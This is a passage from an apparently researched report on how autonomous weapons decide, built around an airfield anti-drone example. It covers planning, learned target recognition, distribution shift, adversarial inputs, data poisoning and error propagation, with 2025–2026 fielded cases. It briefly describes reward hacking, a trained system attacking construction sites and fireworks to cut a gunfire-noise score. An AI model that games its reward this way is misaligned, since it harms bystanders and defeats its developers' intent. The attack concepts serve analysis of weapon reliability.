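When there are too many plans to check, software can examine a random sample and take the best one it finds. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that this can be the simplest or fastest way to get an answer. Reactive systems can also use chance. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner stuck against an obstacle can turn left or right at random to avoid repeating the same failed move forever.

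Suppose the software at the airfield samples 10,000 of the 3.5 billion plans for dealing with five drones. On one run, the best plan in the sample might be to shoot the nearest drone first. On the next, with identical radar data, it might be to shoot the fastest first. Both plans may score well, but the wreckage would fall in different places. An engineer who knew the code and the input could say how likely each plan was, but not which one the gun would follow.

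Boulanin and Verbruggen give this as the reason such algorithms are rare in safety-critical systems. The only work they cite there is a 2002 conference paper, so the claim is weak evidence of what developers do today.

Programmers can also make a random search repeatable. Computers usually generate "random" numbers with a formula that begins from a starting value called a seed. With the same seed, data and computing steps, the software will find the same plan. This helps investigators replay an incident. It is less useful to an operator, who can't work out in advance which plan a given seed will produce.

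### Is a homing missile planning?

Boulanin and Verbruggen use the Meteor as their example of a deliberative weapon. It is an air-to-air missile from the European manufacturer MBDA that can hit aircraft beyond the pilot's visual range. Its goal is to attack a predetermined target. They write that its control system combines sensor data, a world model and a utility function to find the quickest and most energy-efficient route, then tracks the target until it has a chance to attack.

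A missile can home in on an aircraft without comparing any routes, however. The classic method is proportional navigation, which relies on a fact that sailors also use: if another vessel stays on the same bearing while it gets closer, the two are going to collide. The missile therefore steers to stop the line between itself and the target from rotating:

sideways acceleration = N × closing speed × rotation rate of the line of sight

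N is a constant, typically between 3 and 5. With an N of 4, a closing speed of 1,000 metres per second and a line of sight rotating at 0.01 radians per second, the missile accelerates sideways at 40 metres per second squared, about four times the acceleration of gravity. It then measures again and repeats the calculation. This feedback rule maps a sensed situation directly to an action, so a missile that uses only this rule is reactive.

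Engineers can show that, under simplified assumptions, the rule intercepts a target flying in a straight line with the least steering effort when N is 3. In that case, the engineers compared the possible paths while designing the missile, and the missile only applies the result. Someone watching it fly could not tell whether it was following their formula or comparing routes on board.

Boulanin and Verbruggen cite no source for how Meteor's software works. Their description would fit a missile that predicts several paths during the long approach and picks the one that saves the most energy. Meteor can throttle its engine, so its software has to control when it burns fuel, but it could do this with a stored table of engine settings instead of predictions. The example shows how a deliberative missile would work, but it is weak evidence that Meteor is one.

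Even if Meteor plans, it plans a route to a target that someone has chosen. This seems to have been the usual pattern. Roff, who spoke at the same 2016 meeting as Righetti, surveyed more than 230 missiles and bombs deployed by the United States, Russia, China, Germany and France. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, she reports that only some could change their plans after launch, and that this ability mostly concerned navigation rather than the attack itself. Some anti-ship missiles could select among several ships, but apparently by ranking them on preset criteria, which does not require predicting what will happen if the missile hits them.

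Missile defence may come closer to deliberation. Lele, another speaker, said that the American THAAD system, which intercepts ballistic missiles, calculates the incoming missile's path and then uses the most effective of the available batteries. The Patriot's automatic mode, by contrast, used the first launcher available. If THAAD's software chooses by predicting how well each battery would perform, it is comparing outcomes, but only to decide how to intercept a missile that the system has already classified as a threat.

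### Does a planner do only what it was programmed to do?

*JDP 0-30.2*, the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre's 2017 guide to unmanned aircraft for the British armed forces, includes predictability in its definitions of automated and autonomous systems. An *automated* system follows a predefined set of rules, and anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An *autonomous* system works out how to bring about a desired state and chooses among alternative courses of action. According to the definition, an autonomous aircraft's overall activity will be predictable, but "individual actions may not be".

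Righetti's argument seems to support the opposite view. He says that machines, including those that use machine learning, "just do what they are programmed to do", however complex the program. He attributes unpredictability to uncertain surroundings, complex algorithms and unexpected failures, not to a machine suddenly deciding to act outside its program. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite him when they say that flexible behaviour need not be unpredictable.

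The two positions are compatible because they concern people with different information. The British definition fits the commander of a drone ordered to patrol an area and return to base. The commander can expect the drone to do so but may not know whether it will pass a storm on the left or the right. Righetti's argument fits an engineer who has the code, the weather data and the drone's exact position, and who could calculate the turn provided that the search doesn't use chance.

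Righetti's point implies a limit on what can go wrong. The airfield gun chooses among the actions its programmers gave it, so it can't decide to attack the next town or refuse to work. But "what it was programmed to do" covers everything that follows from the code, including results nobody intended, such as the gun shooting down the light aircraft. Righetti also says that nobody can list every combination of events that might lead to a failure, and that developers can usually offer only probabilities.

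The British formula also suits weapons poorly, because a single action by a gun can kill someone, while the individual turns of a patrol flight hardly matter as long as the aircraft covers the area and comes back. A commander may know that the gun will shoot down most attacking drones over a month, but it is more important to know whether it will fire at the aircraft now on approach.

The formula also does not describe a loitering weapon like the Harpy, whose individual responses are predictable but whose overall result is not. The ICRC's distinction between narrow and broad predictability describes both cases better.

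The British guide also said that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and were unlikely to for many years. Watts objects in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, written for a parliamentary inquiry, that the phrase about understanding "higher-level intent" set a very high and possibly unattainable technical bar and departed from the definitions many other states used. The government's page for *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)* (2017) now lists the guide as withdrawn and superseded. *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* quotes the committee's complaint that Britain had no operational definition of autonomous weapons.

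More recent Ministry of Defence wording, quoted in techUK's *Call for evidence* (2026), describes autonomous systems as able to "sense, decide, and act with some degree of independent decision making". It drops the reference to understanding intent and does not mention predictability. A reactive system could meet this description, depending on how one reads "independent".

### Planning in military systems in 2025 and 2026

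The clearest named example of search in military software is a route planner, which chooses paths rather than targets. DSIAC's *Autonomous Systems*, an undated listing from a US defence information centre, describes Automated Impacts Routing, which uses a modified version of A* to plan paths around bad weather and obstacles. Because the listing names the algorithm, an outsider can tell that the software compares alternatives.

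The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet-powered drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, are much closer to combat. According to slides from AFLCMC, the centre that manages the Air Force's aircraft programmes, people will give these drones "intent-based commands" and monitor them instead of flying them directly. In October 2026, an F-22 pilot gave high-level directives in flight to one of the drones, built by Anduril (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). The following month, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that Shield AI's Hivemind software had enabled several of the drones to fly in formation and carry out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range.

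A drone that receives a goal from a pilot and works out how to reach it would be deliberative. But these reports do not explain how the software turns the pilot's directive into a manoeuvre. It might predict and score alternative manoeuvres, possibly with a world model learned from data. Or it might run a prepared sequence for each command, which would make it reactive, though the two would look the same to the pilot.

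The drones also have two separate kinds of software. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, "mission autonomy" software carries out complex actions from a pilot's basic directions, while "flight autonomy" software handles basic operation and safety. In February 2026, Anduril switched its drone from one mission autonomy program to another during a flight. If one program follows rules and the other plans, a switch like this changes how the aircraft decides. To predict the aircraft's response, one has to know both its model and which program is running.

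The US Navy described its own progress more cautiously. NAVAIR (2026), its aviation procurement command, announced in January that an autonomous aircraft had carried out a test mission beyond the visual range of its remote operator. The Navy and Shield AI had validated the control laws and basic autonomous behaviours in a demonstration the previous August. An official on the programme said the new test was "laying the foundation for allowing autonomous mission planning in the future".

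## Learning systems: behaviour derived from data

The reactive airfield team specified a minimum speed, and the deliberative team specified a penalty for hitting the wrong object. The learning team instead collects 20,000 radar tracks and camera images, has people label each one "hostile drone" or "other", and runs an algorithm that learns to tell the two apart.

Learning from data suits problems where people can recognize the answer but can't state the rule. Most people can point out a drone in a photograph, but no programmer can list the pixel values that identify one against every sky and from every angle. A model that had learned to tell drones from transports could spare the friendly transport that the reactive gun fired at, because the two look different even when they fly at the same speed.

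### Fitting parameters to examples

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. In *supervised learning*, the training algorithm runs the formula on a labelled example, measures how far the output is from the label, and moves each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error:

new parameter = old parameter − step size × slope of the error

The slope is how fast the error grows as the parameter increases. A simple model might have one parameter, *w*, which it multiplies by a single input, such as the strength of the flicker that propellers add to a radar echo. An output near 1 means "hostile drone". If *w* is 0.3 and the input is 2, the output is 0.6. The label is 1, so the squared error is 0.16 and its slope is −1.6. With a step size of 0.1, *w* rises to 0.46 and the output to 0.92.

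Image-recognition networks apply the same procedure to millions of parameters at once. One that appears in the tests below, ConvNeXt-Small, has about 50 million.

Developers commonly split their labelled examples at random into a training set and a test set (Colijn and Podar, 2025, *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*). Testing the model on examples kept out of training measures how well it handles new examples of the same kind, but not how it will handle anything else.

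### Learning from rewards

*Reinforcement learning* uses a score instead of labels. The team puts the software in a simulator, lets it try actions, and rewards it according to what happens. Suppose the rewards are the deliberative team's scores. At first the software fires or waits at random. If firing earns an average of 40 in one kind of situation and waiting earns 10, the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make firing more likely there. After many trials, the software has a *policy*, a learned mapping from situations to actions.

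The trained policy no longer contains the scores that the deliberative gun uses every time it chooses. If the commander wants to cut the penalty for a wrong hit from 400 to 300, the deliberative team changes one number, while the learning team has to train the policy again and then find out what else changed in its behaviour.

Omitting something from the rewards causes the same trouble as omitting it from a value function. If the rewards leave out falling wreckage, nothing in training steers the policy away from shots over the road. The policy may also learn to earn the reward in ways the developers never intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Colijn and Podar imagine a system that has to reduce the sound of gunfire in a conflict zone and starts attacking construction sites and fireworks. The scenario is extreme, but it follows from how training normally works, which is to raise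 whatever number the developers chose to measure.

### Same input, same output, and still hard to predict

If a model is frozen after training, its parameters stay fixed and every copy remains identical, whereas a model that learns in service keeps changing its parameters. Warnings about learning weapons often fail to distinguish between the two. Colijn and Podar write that self-adaptive systems may alter their operating parameters beyond what people can monitor, but this concern does not apply to frozen models.

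The airfield team's frozen model normally gives the same output for the same image, but the team knows that output in advance only for images it has already tried. The reactive team could describe its gun's response to every possible speed with one number, whereas the learning team's model has millions of numbers, none of which stands for a wing or a propeller. The learning team also cannot test every possible image. The number of possible grey images of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, has more than 24,000 digits.

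A model may also have learned something other than what its developers think. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested this on images from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which can image the ground in any weather, day or night. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested recognition software on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. The model ConvNeXt-Small identified 99.1% of its test images correctly.

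Shaya then trained and tested the same network on images with the vehicle blanked out, leaving only a narrow frame of ground around the edge. It still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Other researchers had found the reason two decades earlier. The training and test images of each vehicle share the same background clutter, so the network can identify the vehicle from the ground around it.

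This result shows that a network can use the ground, but not that it does so when given the whole image. Two older studies that Shaya reviews offer stronger evidence that it does. In one, researchers mapped which pixels influenced a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that it relied on the background for six of the ten vehicles. In the other, removing the background cut a trained network's accuracy from 98% to 33%, nearly as much as masking the vehicle did. Part of that drop may have occurred because images without a background were unfamiliar to the network.

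Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a network that had first been trained on about 180,000 radar images. SARATR-X and ConvNeXt both scored 99.1% on whole MSTAR images, but from the background alone SARATR-X scored 79.2%, almost six points more than ConvNeXt. This difference doesn't appear in the standard scores. Researchers found it only by guessing what the shortcut might be and designing an experiment to expose it, and there may be other shortcuts that nobody has thought to look for.

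### When the world differs from the data

Such a shortcut works until the background changes. That change is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use.

To measure its effect, Shaya used ATRNet-STAR, a newer set of radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. Shaya trained the network on images of vehicles standing on sandstone and bare soil, then tested it on new scenes of a factory, a city and a woodland.

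| What the network received | Accuracy on held-back images from the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Guessing would give 2.5%. In the new scenes, the network did better without the background than with it, so the background was causing errors. But removing it recovered only 8 of the 74 points the network had lost, so most of the loss has some other cause. The "vehicle only" square was also bigger than most of the vehicles, so it still contained some ground.

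These figures show that a high score in familiar surroundings can be a poor guide to performance elsewhere. An engineer who saw only the 96.8% would have had no reason to expect 22.8%. The figures are not error rates for any weapon, and telling 40 similar civilian vehicles apart is harder than telling a tank from a lorry.

The angle from which the radar looks down also affects accuracy. Shaya trained networks on images from some angles and tested them at others, always with the same number of images. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% when it was 30 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Spreading the images over more angles did not help. A network trained only at 30 degrees scored 71.0% at 45 degrees, while one trained at both 15 and 30 degrees scored 63.9%.

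Another of Shaya's tests resembles a common military problem, in which a force has good images of most vehicles but not of a new one. At a gap of 45 degrees, the network recognized 22.4% of images when its training included none from the test angle. When training included images from that angle for most vehicles, accuracy on the remaining few fell to 9.0%, because the network labelled most of their images as vehicles it had been trained on from that angle. If a weapon's training images cover the enemy's vehicles well but an ally's new truck badly, the model may label the truck as an enemy vehicle.

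Wars produce such shifts quickly. Colijn and Podar mention changes of uniform, which make combatants harder to recognize, and surroundings that change as the fighting continues. Engineers often say that a model "drifts" or "degrades" when conditions no longer match its training data, though a frozen model itself does not change. Developers can also make a model perform worse in some conditions through the way they validate it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* describes a weapon trained on many kinds of terrain but validated only in temperate Europe. Repeatedly tuning it to pass the European tests can make it perform worse in the tropics, even though its training data included them.

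### When hostile drones are rare

A model can keep its accuracy on every kind of object and still raise much less reliable alarms if the mix of objects changes. Suppose the airfield classifier detects 98% of hostile drones and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. The team tested it on 10,000 objects, half of them hostile, so 98% of its alarms were correct. At the airfield, only 100 of every 10,000 objects are hostile, so it would raise 98 correct alarms and 198 false ones, and only about a third of its alarms would be correct.

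| Hostile objects among 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,900 | 100 | 2% |
| 100 | 98 | 198 | 67% |
| 10 | About 10 | About 200 | 95% |

One alarm in fifty was wrong in the test, but two in three are wrong at the airfield, so a gun that fires at every alarm there will mostly shoot at birds and friendly aircraft. In a quiet month, nineteen in twenty alarms could be wrong. If migrating birds raise the false-alarm rate from 2% to 4%, the airfield gets 396 false alarms for the same 98 true ones.

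The same arithmetic applies to a written rule with the same error rates. Learning can add a further error, because the model's confidence can reflect the proportion of hostile objects in its training data. A model trained on equal numbers of hostile and harmless objects may assign a 98% probability that a flagged object is hostile, when the true figure at this airfield is 33%. Using the deliberative team's scores, the expected score for firing is +90 at 98% but about −235 at 33%.

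The team can correct for a new mix if it knows the mix, or it can require stronger evidence before the gun fires and accept that more drones will get through. But the attacker decides how many drones to send and can change the number overnight.

### Inputs designed to deceive

An opponent can also look for inputs that a particular model gets wrong, which researchers call *adversarial inputs*. The simplest image model illustrates why they work. It multiplies each pixel's value by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the image "hostile drone" if the total is positive.

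Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a drone scores +1. An attacker who knows the weights changes every pixel by 2% of the brightness range, darkening those with positive weights and brightening those with negative ones. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0002, but together they lower it by 2, so the drone scores −1 and the model classifies it as harmless. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by only about 0.02, because the changes mostly cancel out. A model can therefore pass many tests on randomly noisy images and still misclassify an image that an attacker has deliberately altered.

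Large networks are more complicated, but carefully chosen small changes to their input can fool them too. Having a copy of the model helps an attacker, who can sometimes recover one from a crashed weapon. Ukrainian specialists have analysed software from captured Russian drones. Ukraine encrypts the AI software on its own drones to make them harder to reverse engineer, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

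On a battlefield, an attacker has to work with paint, netting, decoys and jamming, and can't set individual pixels. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of radar recognition, treats resistance to adversarial changes and jamming as a separate requirement from coping with new targets and new imaging conditions. The separation makes sense because an attacker, unlike ordinary variation, can deliberately target the model's weakest point.

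Even a crude manipulation can greatly reduce accuracy. Shaya cites an experiment by Geng and colleagues in which accuracy on the MSTAR vehicles fell to between 50% and 60% when they swapped the background clutter in the test images. An enemy could exploit this by choosing where to park a tank, without knowing the network's weights. Shaya's own 2026 tests involved no adversary, but the network still scored 8 points lower on cluttered new scenes than on images of the vehicle alone.

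However, CSIS reports that Ukraine's learned recognition software counters decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. It adds that the models need continuous updates from the battlefield as the enemy gets better at evasion. Each update can fix a weakness the enemy has found, but the new model will have weaknesses that nobody has found yet.

### A threshold that moves by itself

Updates need not wait for an engineer. Suppose the airfield's operators are tired of slow drones slipping under the reactive gun's 50 m/s limit, and the team lets the gun adjust the limit itself. After each object that closes on the runway, the limit moves a tenth of the way towards that object's speed:

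new limit = old limit + 0.1 × (observed speed − old limit)

This is in-service learning with a single parameter. If the next object flies at 30 m/s, the limit drops to 48 m/s. After a second object at that speed it drops to 46.2 m/s, and after ten it is about 37 m/s. The gun is then using a limit that nobody chose or tested.

After fourteen such objects, the limit falls below 35 m/s, the speed of the light aircraft with the failing engine. The gun fires at that aircraft in the afternoon, though it would not have done so in the morning and its code has not changed. An engineer can still work out the response exactly, but needs the speed of every object that has approached since the last reset. Narrow predictability depends on the weapon's history, much as the Patriot's tracking error in 1991 depended on how long the computer had been running.

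The attacker can add to that history. If five fast decoys approach at 100 m/s, the limit rises to 70.5 m/s. The gun then lets through an attacking drone at 70 m/s but still fires on a friendly transport landing at 72 m/s. The plan works even if the gun shoots down all five decoys, because they only had to appear on the radar. Deliberately corrupting the data a system learns from is called *data poisoning*.

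Frozen models can also be poisoned if someone adds false examples or labels to the training data before the freeze. Labels can be wrong by accident too, a problem that *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) addresses using the MSTAR vehicles. Developers have a chance to find the corruption in a frozen model before delivery, whereas corruption learned in service affects the weapon's next shot.

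A learning system can lose what it learned earlier. Each new object reduces the influence of everything before it by a tenth, so after 44 objects the team's original 50 m/s accounts for less than 1% of the limit. Neural networks have a more serious form of this problem, called *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new examples overwrites parameters that older abilities depended on. After a winter of training on small quadcopters, a classifier may get worse at recognizing fixed-wing drones, and the crew may not notice until one arrives.

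Weapons that start out identical also diverge as they learn. Suppose two airfields each record five objects at 30 m/s and five at 70 m/s, but in opposite orders. The limit ends at about 53 m/s where the slow objects came first and about 47 m/s where the fast ones did. The same drone at 50 m/s would draw fire at the second airfield but not at the first. If twenty airfields each had such a gun, all twenty would soon behave differently. That removes the danger Scharre saw in identical weapons sharing one flaw, but testing one gun would no longer show how the others behave.

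One remedy is to restrict what the system may learn. A speaker at the ICRC's 2016 meeting, whose remarks appear in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, said that a weapon might adapt in some functions while its programming or hardware strictly limits others. The airfield team could keep the limit between 45 and 55 m/s and test the gun across that range. The gun would then not fire on the light aircraft, but it would also miss drones flying at 30 m/s, which the team had hoped to stop by letting the limit move.

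Fixing the function that fires is not always enough either. The same speaker described a ground robot that has strict rules about what it may attack but complete freedom in how it reaches its target, and so could do harm by driving through a village on the way.

### What armed forces have fielded

*Autonomous weapons are already here* (World Economic Forum, 2017), summarising SIPRI's findings, reported that the use of machine learning in weapons was "still experimental" because it posed fundamental problems of predictability. The war in Ukraine has since made learned target recognition a routine part of armed drones.

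CSIS found that Ukrainian developers train small models on small datasets, so that the models run on cheap chips and developers can retrain them quickly. Recognition ranges grew from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. In 2024, Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a per cent of the nearly two million drones Ukraine built that year.

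The software is mainly used in the last part of the flight, where jamming often cuts the link to the pilot. A person selects the target, and the software can then fly the final 100 to 1,000 metres alone (Breaking Defense, 2025). CSIS estimates that drones with autonomous navigation succeed around 70 to 80% of the time, compared with 10 to 20% for drones without it, and says that one or two drones with it can now do the work of eight or nine without it.

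These figures come from a study that relied on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have products to sell. CSIS also notes that precision is not very high and that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius". The percentages are good evidence that the drones arrive more often, but they don't measure how often a drone hits the wrong thing.

By late 2026, dozens of Ukrainian units were using one such drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, whose onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test in which a pilot picked out a moving car on a screen, waited for a red flash that meant the drone had locked on, and let go of the controls. The drone then flew itself to the car. Its neural network draws on hours of combat footage to recognize vehicles, tanks and flying objects.

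Although part of its behaviour is learned, a drone in this mode is not an autonomous weapon system, because a person selects the target. The maker insists on this human role, but its founder told NPR that technology of this kind can choose a target autonomously. The classification may therefore depend on a setting rather than the hardware.

Russia's drones need sorting more carefully, because official and press accounts use "AI" for several different things. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, describes three of them:

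- The Molniya is a cheap strike drone, and all its mass-produced versions have basic terminal guidance. The operator locks on to a target, and the software follows a moving object that stands out from its surroundings. It does not classify what the object is. A programmer could write such a tracker by hand, so the label "AI" is no proof that the drone learned anything.
- The Lancet is a more expensive loitering munition whose maker has reportedly retrained its neural networks on larger sets of data. One operator described a feature that takes over the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one much-publicized strike doubted that the drone was flying itself.
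- The V2U reportedly runs a trained network called YOLOv5 and uses it to search for and select targets. Ukrainian investigators found modems in drones from the summer of 2025, but none in those from October and November, which had no means of receiving an operator's commands.

The V2U is the strongest candidate for a fielded autonomous weapon system with learned targeting. Without a modem, nobody can approve its choice of target after launch. It is less clear what it can recognize. Bondar writes that it picks out targets by contrast, shape and motion rather than by semantic classification. That is odd for YOLOv5, a widely available detector that normally gives each object a class such as "car" or "person".

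Bondar also cites a report from May 2025 that seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a crowd of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. She takes this as a sign that the group selected its target autonomously. But drones that Ukraine intercepted in the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have been involved.

A few months after Bondar's study, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which she co-wrote, concluded that nobody had fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", although the V2U came closest. The difference is largely one of definition. The later paper's term describes a drone that receives a goal, plans its own route, finds the target and chooses how to strike it. A weapon can do much less and still meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system, as a landmine does.

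Lists of "AI weapons" mix all these cases. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* lists the Lancet, the Turkish Kargu and many other systems as deployed, based on public information from 2019 to 2024, and describes the Lancet as identifying targets independently. The doubts of Bondar's Ukrainian sources are a reason to check each entry before relying on it.

The supply of training data is also growing. Hale (2026) reported in June 2026, in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, that the company Enabled Intelligence was going to train drone models on 500,000 hours of video from the war. Real combat footage should narrow the gap between training and use, at least for another war that looks like this one. The same models would face the kind of change that Shaya measured if they were used over a jungle or a desert city.

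### Does any fielded weapon learn in service?

Several armed forces update learned software after deployment, but the known examples do this by replacing one frozen model with another.

The Aegis combat system, which defends US and allied warships, is the most prominent example. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More* explains that people download the mission data, specialists analyse it at a company centre, and the results go into new "weights" files, which hold the model's parameters. Defence Industry Europe's *Lockheed Martin advances AI-enabled Aegis system to counter drone threats* makes this sound like in-service learning. It describes machine learning in each Aegis-equipped platform that lets the system "learn and adapt" without major software upgrades, and updates that take days or hours instead of months. Lockheed Martin also writes that built-in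 algorithms make Aegis "continually" better at detecting threats, which leaves open whether anything changes on board between updates.

The US Navy and Lockheed Martin have demonstrated a faster way to update sonar classifiers. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed demonstrates AI-enabled sonar classifier updates during RIMPAC*, operators added newly identified underwater sounds to a classifier during a naval exercise and sent the updated model back to deployed aircraft. People decided what went into the update, and the classifier identifies sounds but does not launch weapons.

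Russia's Mushtra-E, a retraining kit for drones, comes closer to removing people from the cycle. It automatically collects and checks data, retrains the model and sends the new version back to the aircraft, and one version of the kit is for tactical units in the field. It accepts only trusted data from the user's own drones. This keeps out files an enemy has tampered with, but an enemy could still stage scenes for the drones to film. Bondar found no public confirmation that AI software from the kit's maker, Kronshtadt, is in use on drones or at operators' workstations, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

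None of these is a confirmed case of a fielded weapon that changes its own parameters while it operates. Armed forces have reasons to keep such weapons secret, and manufacturers have reasons to call ordinary updates "learning", so the public evidence could understate or overstate how many exist. They are probably still rare, because retraining at a base gives most of the benefit and lets engineers test the new model and go back to the old one if it fails.

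That advantage shrinks as the update cycle shortens. When updates took months, there was time to test each model on old threats as well as new ones, and to decide whether it needed a new legal review. If a new weights file arrives every few hours, a crew may go on watch with a model that has had little more testing than the airfield gun's 37 m/s limit.

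## Weapons that combine the types, and objections to the classification

Each of the three airfield teams used one method throughout. Suppose a fourth team mixes them in a patrol drone that carries a camera and one small missile. An operator watches and can call the drone back. Its software has three parts:

- A learned classifier labels what the camera sees and gives a confidence, such as "hostile drone, 97%".
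- A planner compares routes and picks the one that brings the drone into firing position soonest without crossing the landing path.
- A fixed rule permits release of the missile only if the label is "hostile drone", the confidence is at least 95% and the target is inside the airfield fence.

All three parts contribute to a single engagement, so the drone as a whole has no one type, although each part does.

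### Layers in robot software

Roboticists have long combined planning with reflexes, because planning takes time. If a drone's planner needs a second to compare routes, an attacker flying at 70 m/s covers 70 metres in that time. *SkiROS2* (2023), which presents a control platform for robots, says that purely deliberative systems ignore new observations while they carry out a plan, and that most modern robots use layered hybrids instead.

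The usual design has three layers, according to *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Navy (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008). The bottom layer reacts almost instantly to sensor input. The top layer handles planning, learning and interaction with people. The middle layer supervises the bottom layer and translates plans into commands that the bottom layer can execute. On the patrol drone, the bottom layer could swerve around a bird while the top layer was still working out a route.

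Predictability depends partly on which layer can override the others. If the bottom layer can override the planner, the drone may fly a path that the planner never scored. *LAAIR* (2018), a design for robots that work around people, puts a reactive layer in overall control. This layer calls the planner only for tasks that programmers can't break down in advance, so developers can always trace what the robot did to some part of its top-level program. That helps them explain an action afterwards, but they still have to run the planner to know which route it will choose.

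*Deliberative Acting, Online Planning and Learning with Hierarchical Operational Models* (2020) goes further by merging the two layers. Its software reacts to events using a library of procedures and calls a planner at each decision, so there is no clear boundary between reacting and planning.

### How an error passes through parts that work

Suppose the patrol drone's camera picks up the light aircraft with the failing engine, and the classifier labels it "hostile drone, 97%". The software estimates distance from apparent size, assuming that a hostile drone has a wingspan of 2 metres. The aircraft's wingspan is 11 metres, so at 1,100 metres it looks as wide as a drone would at 200 metres.

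The planner finds the best route to a target 200 metres away. By the same estimate, the target is inside the fence, so the rule permits release. In fact the aircraft is outside the fence, above the public road. The planner and the rule both worked correctly, and an engineer who knew the label could have predicted what each would do. But the engineer could not have predicted the label from the classifier's code, so the engagement was no easier to predict than its first step.

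*Socially-Aware Autonomous Doorway Traversal and Payload Delivery for Emergency Assistance* (2026) describes a civilian robot in which a detector feeds a behaviour tree, a branching set of instructions that determines what the robot does next. Similarly, in two of the test scenarios, every failure came from detection and none from planning or movement.

A safety rule protects much better if it has its own source of information. Suppose the classifier mislabels 2% of friendly aircraft, and a fence check based on the airfield radar wrongly places 5% of those outside the fence inside it. If the errors are independent, both safeguards fail for 0.1% of friendly aircraft outside the fence. If the fence check instead uses the classifier's label to estimate distance, it tends to fail whenever the label is wrong, and both could fail for close to 2%.

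*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose camera mount shifts after a knock, which makes an obstacle seem further from the robot's path than it is. A collision monitor that uses the same estimate of the obstacle's position may also approve the path. As the robot turns, the obstacle leaves the camera's view, so acting on the error also removes the evidence that could have corrected it.

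In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car that used a chain of this kind hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software first labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, and later switched several times between these labels and "bicycle".

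Each time the label changed, the software that predicted her path discarded its record of where she had been. It therefore treated her as stationary or as traffic moving along the next lane. Its design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The system recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

Fixed rules then delayed and limited the braking. Uber was worried about false alarms, so the software held back emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator a chance to act. The operator had been looking down for five of the last six seconds. After that delay, the software could brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision altogether, and by then it was too late for that. So the system sounded an alert and began to plan a gentle slowdown.

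The car first detected the woman from more than 100 metres away, and it could have stopped in about 40 metres without exceeding its braking limits. Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the object's label changes, and brakes as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision.

Some errors fade before they do any harm. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) models this for self-driving vehicles. It assumes that an error in one module immediately raises the rate of errors in the next, and that the effect then decays:

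added error rate = α × e^(−βt)

Here α is the initial strength of the effect, *t* is the time since the error, and β measures how quickly new sensor data override the effect. If β is 1 per second, less than 5% of the effect is left after three seconds. This correction helps only if the weapon waits before firing. The British board thought the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had held fire.

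Designers can also have the planner receive the probability that a label is correct, along with the label itself. *Commonsense Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2026) reports that in most current systems each module treats the previous one's output as correct. With the deliberative team's original scores, firing at an object that is 60% likely to be hostile scores −100, but it scores +100 if the planner receives only the word "hostile" and treats it as certain.

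Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) tested this on a driving benchmark in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* and found that the method that passed uncertainty on to the planner coped better with complex situations. They also warn that such planners may be sensitive to badly calibrated uncertainty. The airfield classifier's overconfidence when hostile drones were rare is an example of bad calibration.

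### When separate systems interact

The same problems arise between weapons. In 2003, Patriot batteries, AWACS radar aircraft and Aegis ships lacked the links to match their tracks, and the Defense Science Board (2005) wrote that a battery could be "very much alone".

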